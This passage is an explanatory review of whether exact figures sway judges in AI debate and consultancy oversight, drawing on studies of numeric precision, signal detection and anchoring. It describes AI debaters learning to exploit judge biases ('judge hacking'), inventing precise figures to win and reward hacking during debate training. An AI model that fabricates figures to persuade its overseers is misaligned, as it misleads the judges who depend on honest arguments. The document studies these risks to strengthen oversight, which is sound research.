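# Precise figures as a means of persuasion in AI debate and advisor-based oversight

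## How do debate and single-advisor oversight work, and where do figures enter?

Debate and consultancy are two procedures for supervising AI systems. Both belong to *scalable oversight*, the study of how to reward an AI system correctly for work that people cannot efficiently evaluate. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the answer that seems right. In a consultancy, a single AI advisor argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Both procedures depend on how the judge reads arguments, and arguments about technical questions are full of numbers. A debater who claims that a change cut failures "by 4.3%" may sound better informed than one who claims "about a third", whether or not anyone measured the change. If judges reward that impression, the procedure will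 favour exact figures even when they are false.

Some tasks are harder for people to check than others. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the debate procedure, starts with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a picture. It then describes tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip, and finally answers with flaws too subtle for the person to notice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect the problem to spread as AI systems match or exceed people on more tasks.

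Suppose a company's engineers want to know whether a proposed software change removes at least a tenth of the program's failures. The judge, who cannot test the change, hears from two AI systems. One says yes, because the change reduces failures by about a third, and the other says no, because it reduces them by 4.3%.

### One debate and one consultancy

In the original debate design, two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's win is the other's loss. The systems may give the same answer, but experimenters usually assign a correct answer to one and an incorrect answer to the other so that they can measure how often the judge picks the right answer.

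Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran such debates with human judges, and with both people and the language model GPT-4 as debaters. The debaters could read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters that the judge could not see. In the software case, the code and the test logs take the story's place. The judge reads the question and records a probability for each answer, normally close to 50:50. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's, then the judge and debaters take turns. A speech has at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be certified quotes. One round can reveal, on average, no more than 1.8% of the story. The quotes are highlighted so that the judge knows they come word for word from the source, but nothing else in the speech is guaranteed. A log line that records 287 failures could appear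 as a certified quote, while the judge would have only the debater's word for "by 4.3%" in the debater's own prose.

After each round, the judge revises the probabilities and either stops or continues for another round. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who ends with 70% on the right answer scores −0.51, one who ends with 90% on it scores −0.15, and one who ends with 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.32. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so a debater gains only by raising that probability.

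Later experiments simplify the procedure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the AI debaters each wrote three turns of about 100 words, simultaneously. The judge picked an answer and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 before reading the debate and again afterward.

Consultancy removes the opponent. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant has an even chance of being assigned the right answer or the wrong one. The consultant gets twice the space a debater gets, so the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. The judge can also ask questions. In the software case, the judge might ask where 4.3% comes from, but only the advisor who produced the figure could answer.

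Michael and colleagues assigned the advisor the wrong answer half the time to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that rate well. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, that method trains a model to sound truthful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object that consultancy looks artificially weak when the advisor must defend an answer it would not endorse. They use *open consultancy*, in which the advisor works out its own solution and then argues for it. How much debate outperforms consultancy therefore depends partly on which kind of consultancy is used.

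### How the verdict becomes a training signal

The judge's verdict also changes how the model argues in later debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. One copy of the trained model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The training algorithm then made well-rewarded speeches more likely. Human judges are too slow to vote on every exchange, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict their verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Once training ends, the system can answer questions without a debate.

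Debaters thus learn from any consistent pattern in the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues use the term *judge hacking* for systems that learn to exploit a judge's biases. If judges favoured exact figures, training would produce more of them, without anyone having to intend deception. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer reinforces the model's flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

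### The premise, and what it asks of a figure

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a dispute over a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks the weakest point in the one before, until the judge can settle what remains. A liar has to defend every part of the story, because the opponent can win by exposing a single flaw. Irving and colleagues write that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

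The premise works well for some figures, such as the number of primes below a million, which is 78,498. If a debater states a wrong total and then has to give a separate count for each half of the range, at least one of those counts must also be wrong for them to add up to the total. The opponent names the false half, the debater splits it again, and after about twenty splits they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number. Exactness helps the honest side here, because a claim of "about 78,000" would be too loose for the counts of the halves to contradict.

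The 4.3% is a harder case because the judge cannot see the test result. Irving and colleagues warn that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. If the debaters can quote from the log, and the quotes are guaranteed to be accurate, an opponent can expose an invented percentage. Otherwise, the judge must choose between unsupported numbers by how they sound.

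Other writers also see the judge as the weak point. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* distinguishes judges who err predictably, for instance because they start with a skewed belief, from judges whom a debater learns to manipulate. A preference for exact numbers could begin as a predictable error and become a means of manipulation once debaters learn in training to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" among the assumptions their safety argument needs, meaning that judges reward correct answers reliably enough. They also warn of *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. A long analysis that ends in a percentage might be one of these. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists (2019)* concludes that finding out how people judge requires experiments on people.

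### Precision, stated confidence and sheer quantity

An argument can be "quantitative" in several ways, and experiments that test one of them often pass for evidence about another.

*Precision* is how finely a debater states a figure, regardless of whether it is true. "4.3%" is more precise than "about 4%", and both are more precise than "about a third". *Accuracy* is closeness to the truth. If the change really removes 30% of failures, "about a third" is much more accurate than "4.3%", despite being less precise. Even a figure calculated correctly from real data can be more precise than the data support. If the old version failed 300 times in 10,000 runs and the new one 287 times, the drop is 4.3%. But if failures occur at random, two batches of 10,000 runs of the *same* program would differ by more than 13 failures more often than not, so the data don't support the decimal place.

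*Stated confidence* is how sure the speaker claims to be, and it can also be a number. "I am 95% sure that the reduction is about a third" combines high confidence with low precision. "My best estimate is 4.3%, but I would not bet much on it" does the reverse. Some protocols require speakers to put a number on their confidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that when a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, debaters should state a confidence level for each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. In *prover-estimator debate*, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one system breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each of them a probability. Over many debates, one can compare such probabilities with how often the speaker turns out to be right, a test that cannot be applied to a figure like "4.3%".

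*Quantity* is the number of quantified claims. A debater might add to the 4.3% that the team tested 11 modules over 6 releases and read 212 bug reports. An opponent with a hundred words cannot answer all of that. Under the rules, refuting one point should be enough, but Irving and colleagues concede that a judge may still believe a convincing point after seeing a weaker one refuted. Kenton and colleagues saw a related effect in early trials without word limits. The critic's speeches kept getting longer until it won on almost every problem, which they attribute to the judge's preference for length. They measured words, not figures, so the result is only indirect evidence about quantity and almost no evidence about precision.

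No debate experiment appears to have varied the precision of a figure while holding everything else constant. Most of the evidence on how judges respond to exact numbers comes from studies of related effects, and judging how much of it carries over requires keeping these three apart.

### What it means to be swayed regardless of accuracy

A judge can reasonably side with the debater who gives an exact figure, since that debater may have read the log. The judge is at fault if the figure moves them towards that debater by the same amount whether the debater is right or wrong. In that case, precision sways the judge *regardless of accuracy*.

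Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two possibilities. *Sensitivity* is how well a judge tells right from wrong. *Bias*, or the *criterion*, is how readily the judge gives a particular response regardless of the truth. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, a study in which people watched videos and tried to spot the liars, notes that poor accuracy can come from low sensitivity, bias, or both. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI models that audit other models' work, whose accuracy can change because they detect errors better or because they flag work as wrong more readily.

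Imagine 200 debates like the one about the software. In each, the experimenters give one side an exact figure, choosing the side so that it is right in 100 debates and wrong in the other 100. They also prepare a version of every debate in which both sides use round numbers. The counts below are invented.

| | Picks the chosen side when it is right (of 100) | Picks the chosen side when it is wrong (of 100) | Correct verdicts (of 200) | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
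|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides use round numbers | 70 | 30 | 140 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Chosen side is exact, judge is swayed | 84 | 48 | 136 | 1.04 | −0.47 |
| Chosen side is exact, judge learns from it | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

The formulas are those that Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, apply to people's judgements of sentences. Let H be the share of debates in which the judge picks the chosen side when it is right, and F the share when it is wrong. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, with 50% at zero. Then

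d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the swayed judge, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.48) is −0.05, which gives a d′ of 1.04 and a c of −0.47. The negative c means the judge leans towards the exact side. Both z values are 0.47 higher than in the round-number debates, which is what "the same amount" means in the definition. The raw counts rise by different amounts, 14 and 18, because a share that is already high has less room to grow. The judge in the bottom row has used the figure well, perhaps by asking for the log line behind it, and tells right from wrong better than before without leaning towards either side.

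The swayed judge's problem would barely change overall accuracy, lowering the number of correct verdicts from 140 to 136. Accuracy can even make exact figures seem helpful. If the side with exact figures happened to be right in 150 of the 200 debates, the same judge would reach 152 correct verdicts. If that side were right in only 50, the total would fall to 120.

An experiment therefore has to place the exact figure on the right side and the wrong side equally often. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with other rhetorical devices, such as jargon and extra length. In debates over detective stories, they gave the device sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. They set X to +1 when side A had the device, −1 when side B had it and 0 when neither did, and fitted

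logit P(judge picks A) = α + βX

Their measure of influence is Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)], where σ converts log-odds to a probability. Δ is 16 percentage points for the swayed judge in the table and zero for the judge who learns. But Δ averages over cases where the exact side is right and cases where it is wrong. A judge who moved from 70 to 84 when the exact side was right, and stayed at 30 when it was wrong, would show a Δ of 7 points even though the judge's accuracy only improved. One needs separate counts for the two cases to establish that precision sways judges regardless of accuracy.

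In the software example, the debater who thinks the change does little always gives the exact figure, so a judge who distrusts big improvements would look like one who favors exact figures. Half the debates should swap the wording, so that the debater claiming a large improvement says "by 31.7%" and the other says "by about a twentieth".

Under the reward scheme of Kenton and colleagues, a debater facing a judge who is swayed by exact figures raises its expected reward by replacing a round number with an exact one. The expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.48 for a debater on the wrong side and from 0.70 to 0.84 for one on the right side, so the debater who is wrong gains slightly more.

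## When is a precise figure evidence that the speaker knows?

A judge who gives extra credit to an exact figure is following a rule that works well in ordinary conversation, where people who have read a test log can quote its figures and people who haven't tend to be vague. The rule stops working once people who haven't read the log also quote exact figures, and a debater rewarded for winning has good reason to do that.

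### Why exact figures sound informed

The philosopher Paul Grice held that conversation is cooperative and that speakers and listeners rely on a few unspoken rules, or maxims. Under these maxims, a speaker should say only what they know to be true, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and avoid needless complexity. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, apply the maxims to figures. A cooperative speaker's figure will therefore be as exact as the listener's purpose requires and the speaker's knowledge allows.

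Listeners can infer from a figure's precision why the speaker chose to be that precise. Zhang and Schwarz showed 45 people two reports of a marathon winner's time, one in hours and minutes and the other down to hundredths of a second. Of these, 82% thought the finer report was more likely to convey that the runner-up had finished close behind. A speaker would have little reason to give hundredths of a second if the winner had been minutes ahead.

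Round numbers suggest that the speaker does not know the exact figure. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people communicate uncertainty. Listeners treat multiples of five as round and usually take them as approximations, so a speaker can say "50" when the value is 52, but saying "52" when it is 50 can seem misleading. Speakers also choose round numbers when they do not know the exact value and want to commit themselves to less.

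An approximation can be the most informative thing a speaker can honestly say. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, imagine a guest who is certain that between 40 and 100 people came to a party, thinks 70 the likeliest number, and sees an 80% chance that it was between 60 and 80. An exact count would go beyond the guest's evidence. "Between 40 and 100" is certain to be true but leaves out the best guess, and "between 60 and 80" would be false if 85 people came. "Around 70" conveys the best guess, suggests that nearby numbers are likelier than distant ones, and does not rule out 85. But a speaker who gives a round number may still know the exact one. Égré and colleagues mention a teacher who knows that the class has 29 students and says "around 30" because nobody needs the exact count.

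Speakers who give an exact figure also risk more blame if it turns out to be wrong. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) compares John, who promised to be at a meeting at "5:00 pm", with Bill, who promised "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15, but John seems to have broken his word more seriously. If speakers expect this blame, they will give exact figures only when they are fairly sure.

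### How well exactness tracks knowledge

People save their exact answers for what they know. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. Each question had up to six scales, ranging from a single interval that covered every possible answer to an exact value. The students marked one interval on whichever scale they felt comfortable with, as if a friend had asked them casually. When they chose the finest of the six scales, they were right 56% of the time. If they had put their best guess on that scale for every question, they would have been right only 5% of the time. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting*, also found that people adjust how precisely they answer from memory to balance accuracy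 against informativeness.

Even so, people give more precise answers than their knowledge supports. When Yaniv and Foster asked another 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the median respondent would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide. For someone who put the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million, the range would be more than a billion people wide. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that respondents often gave more precise answers than they were confident in, particularly when they knew little, even though they could answer as coarsely as they liked. Respondents could avoid this by answering "don't know", but a debater who has to defend an assigned answer cannot do that without conceding.

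Exactness is also more useful for comparing one speaker's answers than for comparing speakers. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 whether research claims would hold up, and gave a range around each estimate. Estimates with ranges 10 points wider tended to be about 2.4 points further from the correct end of the scale. The relationship disappeared when the analysis averaged each person's ranges and errors across claims, so people who habitually gave narrow ranges were not reliably more accurate than others. A debate judge has to choose between speakers, and exactness did not reliably help with that comparison in this study.

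### What listeners want from an estimate

Yaniv and Foster attribute the narrow ranges to listeners' preference for them. In one of their studies, respondents learned that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and then chose the better of two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300". Although only the wide range contains the right answer, 90% preferred the narrow one.

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, modelled such preferences as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and tested the model in three studies in which participants ranked estimates. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give the formula as

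L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

where t is the truth, m the midpoint of the range, g its width, and α the weight that the listener puts on informativeness. L is a loss, so the listener prefers the estimate with the lower value. The first term measures the error in units of the range's own width, which is why John's fifteen minutes count for more than Bill's. The second term grows as the range gets wider and less informative.

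Suppose the true value is 40 and a listener compares the estimates "30 to 50" and "36 to 38". The wide range is centred on 40, and the narrow one misses it.

| Estimate | Midpoint | Width | Error ÷ width | Loss at α = 0.6 | Loss at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 to 50" | 40 | 20 | 0 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| "36 to 38" | 37 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.92 | 2.19 |

At α = 0.6 the listener slightly prefers the range that contains the truth, and at α = 1 clearly prefers the narrower range that misses it. The preference switches at α = 1.5 / ln(10), or about 0.65. According to Isengildina and Mattos, Yaniv and Foster estimated α at 0.74, which implies that their participants would prefer the narrower range.

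The formula also shows how wide a range a speaker should give to please such a listener. If the speaker's best guess is off by e, the loss is lowest when the width is e/α. A range centered on that guess contains the truth only if its width is at least 2e, so whenever α is above 0.5, the listener's preferred range excludes the truth. With α at 0.74 and a guess of 37 that is off by about 3, the ideal range is about "35 to 39". The ratio of error to width is then 0.74, close to the students' typical ratio of 0.70 in the casual-conversation study. The match may be partly luck, but we would expect it if speakers had learned to give listeners what they like.

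Isengildina and Mattos's own experiment is a reason to be cautious about the formula. They asked 39 students how much they would pay for forecasts of a share price, given the price the share eventually reached. The students would pay more for narrower ranges, as the model predicts, but they would also pay about $4 more for a range that contained the final price, and the 1995 formula has no term for that premium. Applied to the example above, the experiment's estimates would make "30 to 50" worth about $2.30 more than "36 to 38". This extrapolates from ranges at most $6 wide, but it suggests that some listeners object more to a range that misses the true value than Yaniv and Foster's participants did.

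The formula heavily penalizes figures that are both exact and wrong. At α = 0.74, "36.9 to 37.1" has a loss of about 13.8, far worse than either answer in the table. But in both experiments the listeners knew the truth when they compared the estimates. A judge who does not know t cannot work out the error and sees only the width, so a wrong exact figure looks more informative at the time of the verdict, whatever the judge would think of it after learning the truth.

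### What rounding throws away

Making everyone speak in round numbers would discard real information. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they said it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues, who tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), measured how much such vagueness reduces accuracy. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. For each forecast they computed a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. They then sorted the forecasts into a few equal bins,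 replaced each one with the midpoint of its bin, and recomputed the scores. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge that", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a scale of terms from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the average increase in error.

| | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
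| Superforecasters (each year's top 2%) | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% |

Rounding increased error by the largest percentage for the best forecasters, partly because their errors were tiny before rounding. Someone who gives 95% to an event that then happens has a Brier score of 0.0025, and rounding the forecast to 75% raises it to 0.0625, which is 25 times as much. On the median question, rounding to seven bins increased the superforecasters' error by 10.2%, which is still a clear loss. For forecasters as a whole, rounding to seven bins did little harm.

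Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person's forecasts could be sorted into before finer distinctions stopped making a detectable difference. The average superforecaster reached 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. Their regression estimates about 3.6 bins for a man of average age and skill who was not a superforecaster. These estimates are cautious, since small losses are hard to detect in people who made few forecasts. Still, they suggest that most people who say "63%" rather than "64%" are exceeding their warranted precision, the most precision their evidence supports.

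A habit of giving precise probabilities did not reliably identify the forecasters whose precision made their forecasts more accurate. Friedman and colleagues expected that forecasters who often avoided multiples of ten would lose more accuracy from rounding. Among people of similar skill and training, they found no reliable relationship, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Because the comparison holds skill constant, it doesn't show whether forecasters who give finer-grained numbers are more skilled in general. It also concerns probabilities, not measured quantities such as the 4.3% drop in failures.

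The tournament scored the forecasters on what happened, and they had no one to persuade, so an invented decimal place could not help them. It could help a debater, whose reward depends on what the judge believes.

### When the uninformed copy the informed

Suppose that half of all advisors are informed. Informed advisors give an exact figure 80% of the time, and otherwise round because the listener needs no more. Uninformed advisors give one 20% of the time. A listener who hears an exact figure can then work out the chance that the advisor is informed:

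(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The figure has raised the chance that the advisor knows from 50% to 80%, so the listener is right to give it weight. If uninformed advisors notice this and can produce exact figures without effort or penalty, they will do so more often.

| How often uninformed advisors give an exact figure | Chance that an advisor with an exact figure is informed | Chance that an advisor with a round figure is informed |
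|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 44% | 100% |

Once uninformed advisors give exact figures as often as informed ones, an exact figure leaves the chance that an advisor is informed at 50%. If uninformed advisors give them even more often, exactness becomes weak evidence that an advisor is uninformed, and only an informed advisor would still risk a round number. If just one advisor in ten is informed to begin with, an exact figure raises the chance only to 31%, even if uninformed advisors don't copy the habit any more than before. Yaniv and Foster's quiz suggests how much copying could lower the accuracy of exact figures. Students' exact answers were right 56% of the time when they chose to give them, but would have been right 5% of the time if they had given exact answers to every question.

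A debater has a strong motive to imitate the precision of a speaker who knows. If exact figures sway the judge, as in the software example, giving one raises the debater's expected reward whichever side it argues, and "4.3%" takes no more effort to write than "about a twentieth".

A debater can also know the facts and still argue for the wrong answer. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, both debaters could read the story and the judge could not. An exact detail from either debater might show that they had read it, but the judge already knew that. The detail would not show who was right, because a well-informed debater can pick true figures that make a wrong answer look good.

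AI systems may not share the human habit of reserving exact figures for what they know. Ulmer and colleagues warn that numbers from machines can imply unjustified precision. They also tested whether five commercial language models used phrases that strengthen or weaken a claim in line with whether their answers were correct. Some models did so almost perfectly, while others sounded surer when they were wrong. This is evidence about stated confidence rather than the precision of figures, but it suggests that a judge would have to learn separately for each model how well its way of speaking indicates whether it is right. Listeners may trust machines less anyway, since Zhang and Schwarz found that exact prices lost their extra influence when a computer program supplied them.

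### What would make copying costly

An exact figure stays informative if giving it disadvantages an uninformed debater more than an informed one. A uniform penalty would not achieve this. If every exact figure used up extra words from the debater's allowance, both kinds of debater would lose the same number of words, and either both would find the figure worth including or neither would.

A check against the evidence separates debaters with a real measurement, who would pass it, from those who invented a figure, but only if failing has consequences. Consider the swayed judge from the earlier example, who sides with a debater on the wrong side in 30% of debates when both sides use round numbers, and in 48% when that debater gives an exact figure. Suppose the debater invents the figure, and that with probability k someone checks it and finds no support for it. If the judge then ignores the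 figure, the debater still wins 30% of those debates, so it loses nothing by trying. If the judge instead rules against the debater, its overall chance of winning is 0.48 × (1 − k). That is below 30% only when k is above 0.375, so more than three in eight invented figures would have to be caught.

Questioning the debater deters made-up figures less than it seems to. An AI system that invented a 4.3% drop in failures can, when asked where the figure comes from, just as easily invent 300 failures before the change and 287 after it. The question deters the debater only if the answer has to match evidence outside its control, such as a log line that it must quote word for word.

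Among people, reputation gives speakers some reason to avoid precise figures they can't support. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which confident speakers persuaded listeners at first and lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong. That depends on listeners learning the truth and remembering who said what. Yaniv and Foster point out that speakers are rewarded for being informative as soon as the listener hears the estimate, but are rewarded for accuracy only after the facts are known. Scoring rules that grade a debater's stated probabilities against the outcome also can't be applied until the outcome is known. A debater in training gets its reward as soon as the judge votes, so if nobody ever learns the answer to a question, the debater is never penalized for giving a wrong figure.

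## How strongly does a stated figure pull a person's own estimate?

A made-up figure can influence a judge who does not fully believe it. People's estimates tend to come out closer to a number they have just considered (the *anchor*), an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Dozens of experiments also suggest that an exact anchor pulls estimates harder than a round one. In nearly all of this research, though, people name a number themselves, while a debate judge picks between two answers.

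### The basic experiment

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In the standard experiment, people first say whether a quantity is larger or smaller than a given number and then estimate the quantity. People asked whether an adult giraffe weighs more or less than 2,100 pounds then give higher estimates than people asked the same question with 800 pounds.

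The *anchoring index* expresses the size of the effect as a share of the distance between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (average estimate with high anchor − average estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the two groups' estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, in *Anchoring in Payment*, tested anchoring with real money at a doughnut stand in Berkeley, California. Customers could pay whatever they liked, but the stand offered some of them a doughnut for "$0.25 or pay what you want" and others for "$1.75 or pay what you want". They paid $0.44 and $1.04 per doughnut on average, so the index is

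(1.04 − 0.44) / (1.75 − 0.25) = 0.40

Customers who saw no suggested price paid $0.66. The low price therefore moved payments 54% of the way from $0.66 to $0.25, while the high price moved them 35% of the way to $1.75. Some customers may have reasonably taken the suggestion as a hint about what a doughnut is worth. The index measures only how far people move, so it doesn't show whether they were wrong to move.

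### How large the effect is, and why it happens

A stated figure, or anchor, has a large effect on people's estimates on average. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pooled 2,601 results, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one, and found an effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a normal curve, a random person who saw the high anchor would give a larger estimate than a random person who saw the low one about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. It was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, measured a different kind of quantity, or only appeared in the background. These exceptions usually don't apply to a debater's figure, because the debater presents it as evidence about the question in dispute.

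Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues found a similar effect on numerical decisions in law. Decisions differed by 0.91 standard deviations between groups given different anchors, and by 0.58 between a group given an anchor and one given none. The evidence on prices is less consistent. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) note that early studies found strong effects on what people would pay for something, or accept in exchange for it, and later studies found weaker effects. Jung and colleagues found anchoring much easier to produce when people only imagined paying.

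Researchers know less about what strengthens or weakens anchoring. Three replications with 657 people in total found anchoring, but no sign that it depended on mental distraction, on how much people enjoy thinking, or on whether they were warned about the effect (Röseler, 2024). But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which mental distraction increased anchoring.

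Researchers also disagree about why anchors affect estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too early. Someone who thinks a software change could plausibly cut failures by 5% to 15% would stop near 5% if the anchor were 4.3%, and near 15% if it were 31.7%. If this explanation is right, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025). Across four experiments with 898 people, they found no effect of time pressure. They still consider some form of adjustment the most promising explanation, perhaps one in which people move back and forth.

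A rival explanation is that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, but Röseler and colleagues point to failed replications of the key results behind this idea. Another is that the anchor changes how large a unit seems. After thinking about 2,100 pounds, people would feel that a pound is small and so use more pounds to describe a giraffe's weight. People may also avoid adjustments that feel extreme. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring (2018)*, participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the experimenters limited adjustments to 6 than when the limit was 15, although the limit had no bearing on the right answer.

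### Do exact anchors pull harder?

*Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reported five studies in which people adjusted their estimates less from exact anchors than from round ones. The exact anchor was sometimes almost equal to the round one, such as 3.998 or 4.002 instead of 4, so its size could hardly explain the difference. Houses listed at prices such as $799,800 also drew higher bids than houses listed at $800,000.

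Two later papers report the same pattern in negotiations. Mason, Lee, Wiley and Ames (2013) found that people made more conciliatory counteroffers to exact opening offers than to round ones, and thought the other side knew more. Loschelder, Stuppi and Trötschel (2014) compared opening offers of €120, €125 and €121.63. The €121.63 offer had the strongest pull and the €120 offer the weakest, so the pull increased with the offer's exactness, not its size.

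*The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 49 studies published on the question by March 2016 found that more precise anchors pull estimates harder. Some studies that failed to find the effect probably went unpublished. Even if the effect is real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, 49 independent studies would all detect it only about once in 56,000 times.

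FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a study by Janiszewski and Uy. In that attempt, Chandler (2023) again found that people adjusted less from exact anchors, but did not find the interaction with motivation that the original study reported.

Jung and colleagues found no benefit from exact anchors when people made real payments. In a related experiment, they let 1,328 customers of an online shop decide what share of their payment should go to the writers of the e-books they bought. The shop set the default share at 49%, 50%, 51%, 89%, 90% or 91%. Customers given defaults of 89%, 90% and 91% chose shares that were on average 0.77, 0.73 and 0.98 percentage points below the default, so they stayed as close to the round 90% as to its exact neighbours. But about two thirds of all customers accepted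 the default, which left little room for exactness to have an effect. The large metastudy, which did not depend on earlier publications, also found that precision had little or no effect.

On this evidence, a precise anchor probably pulls estimates more strongly than a round one in some settings, but by less than the early literature suggested. Which settings these are depends on why precision strengthens the pull.

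### Smaller steps or a more competent speaker?

Janiszewski and Uy propose that people adjust from a precise figure on a finer mental scale than from a round one. A buyer might adjust in steps of $1,000 from a car price of $28,000, but in steps of $250 from $27,750. Four steps down would bring the buyer to $24,000 from the round price and $26,750 from the exact one. Under this explanation, the effect does not depend on who states the number.

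The other explanation is that people take exactness as a sign that the speaker is well informed. An exact price suggests that the seller has researched the car's value, so the buyer stays closer to that price. If so, the effect should disappear when exactness no longer indicates what the speaker knows.

Zhang and Schwarz tested whether the effect of an exact price depends on its source. They told 112 people that a DVD drive sold for either $30 or $29.75 and asked what it cost the retailer. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the exact one. When they were told that a computer program had averaged the prices of three shops, they guessed $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the exact one. If the effect depended only on the numbers, it should have appeared with both sources. However, with an average of 28 people per group,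 the difference between the two sources was only modestly reliable.

In another experiment, Zhang and Schwarz told people that the fifth-ranked basketball player in a list of 110 made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. People then guessed 41.0% for the eighth-ranked player if they had seen 50%, and 47.3% if they had seen 50.2%. For the 108th-ranked player, whose accuracy has little to do with the fifth-ranked player's, the exact figure had no reliable extra effect. Both figures still worked as anchors, since people in a follow-up who had seen either one guessed about 33% for that player, compared with 42% among people who had seen neither.

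### When exact prices backfire

Loschelder and colleagues looked for people who would find an exact price odd. Experienced negotiators know that opening offers are usually fairly round, so they might see a price given to the cent as a sign of incompetence. But if exact prices work by making people adjust away from them in smaller mental steps, experienced negotiators should stay as close to the price as anyone else.

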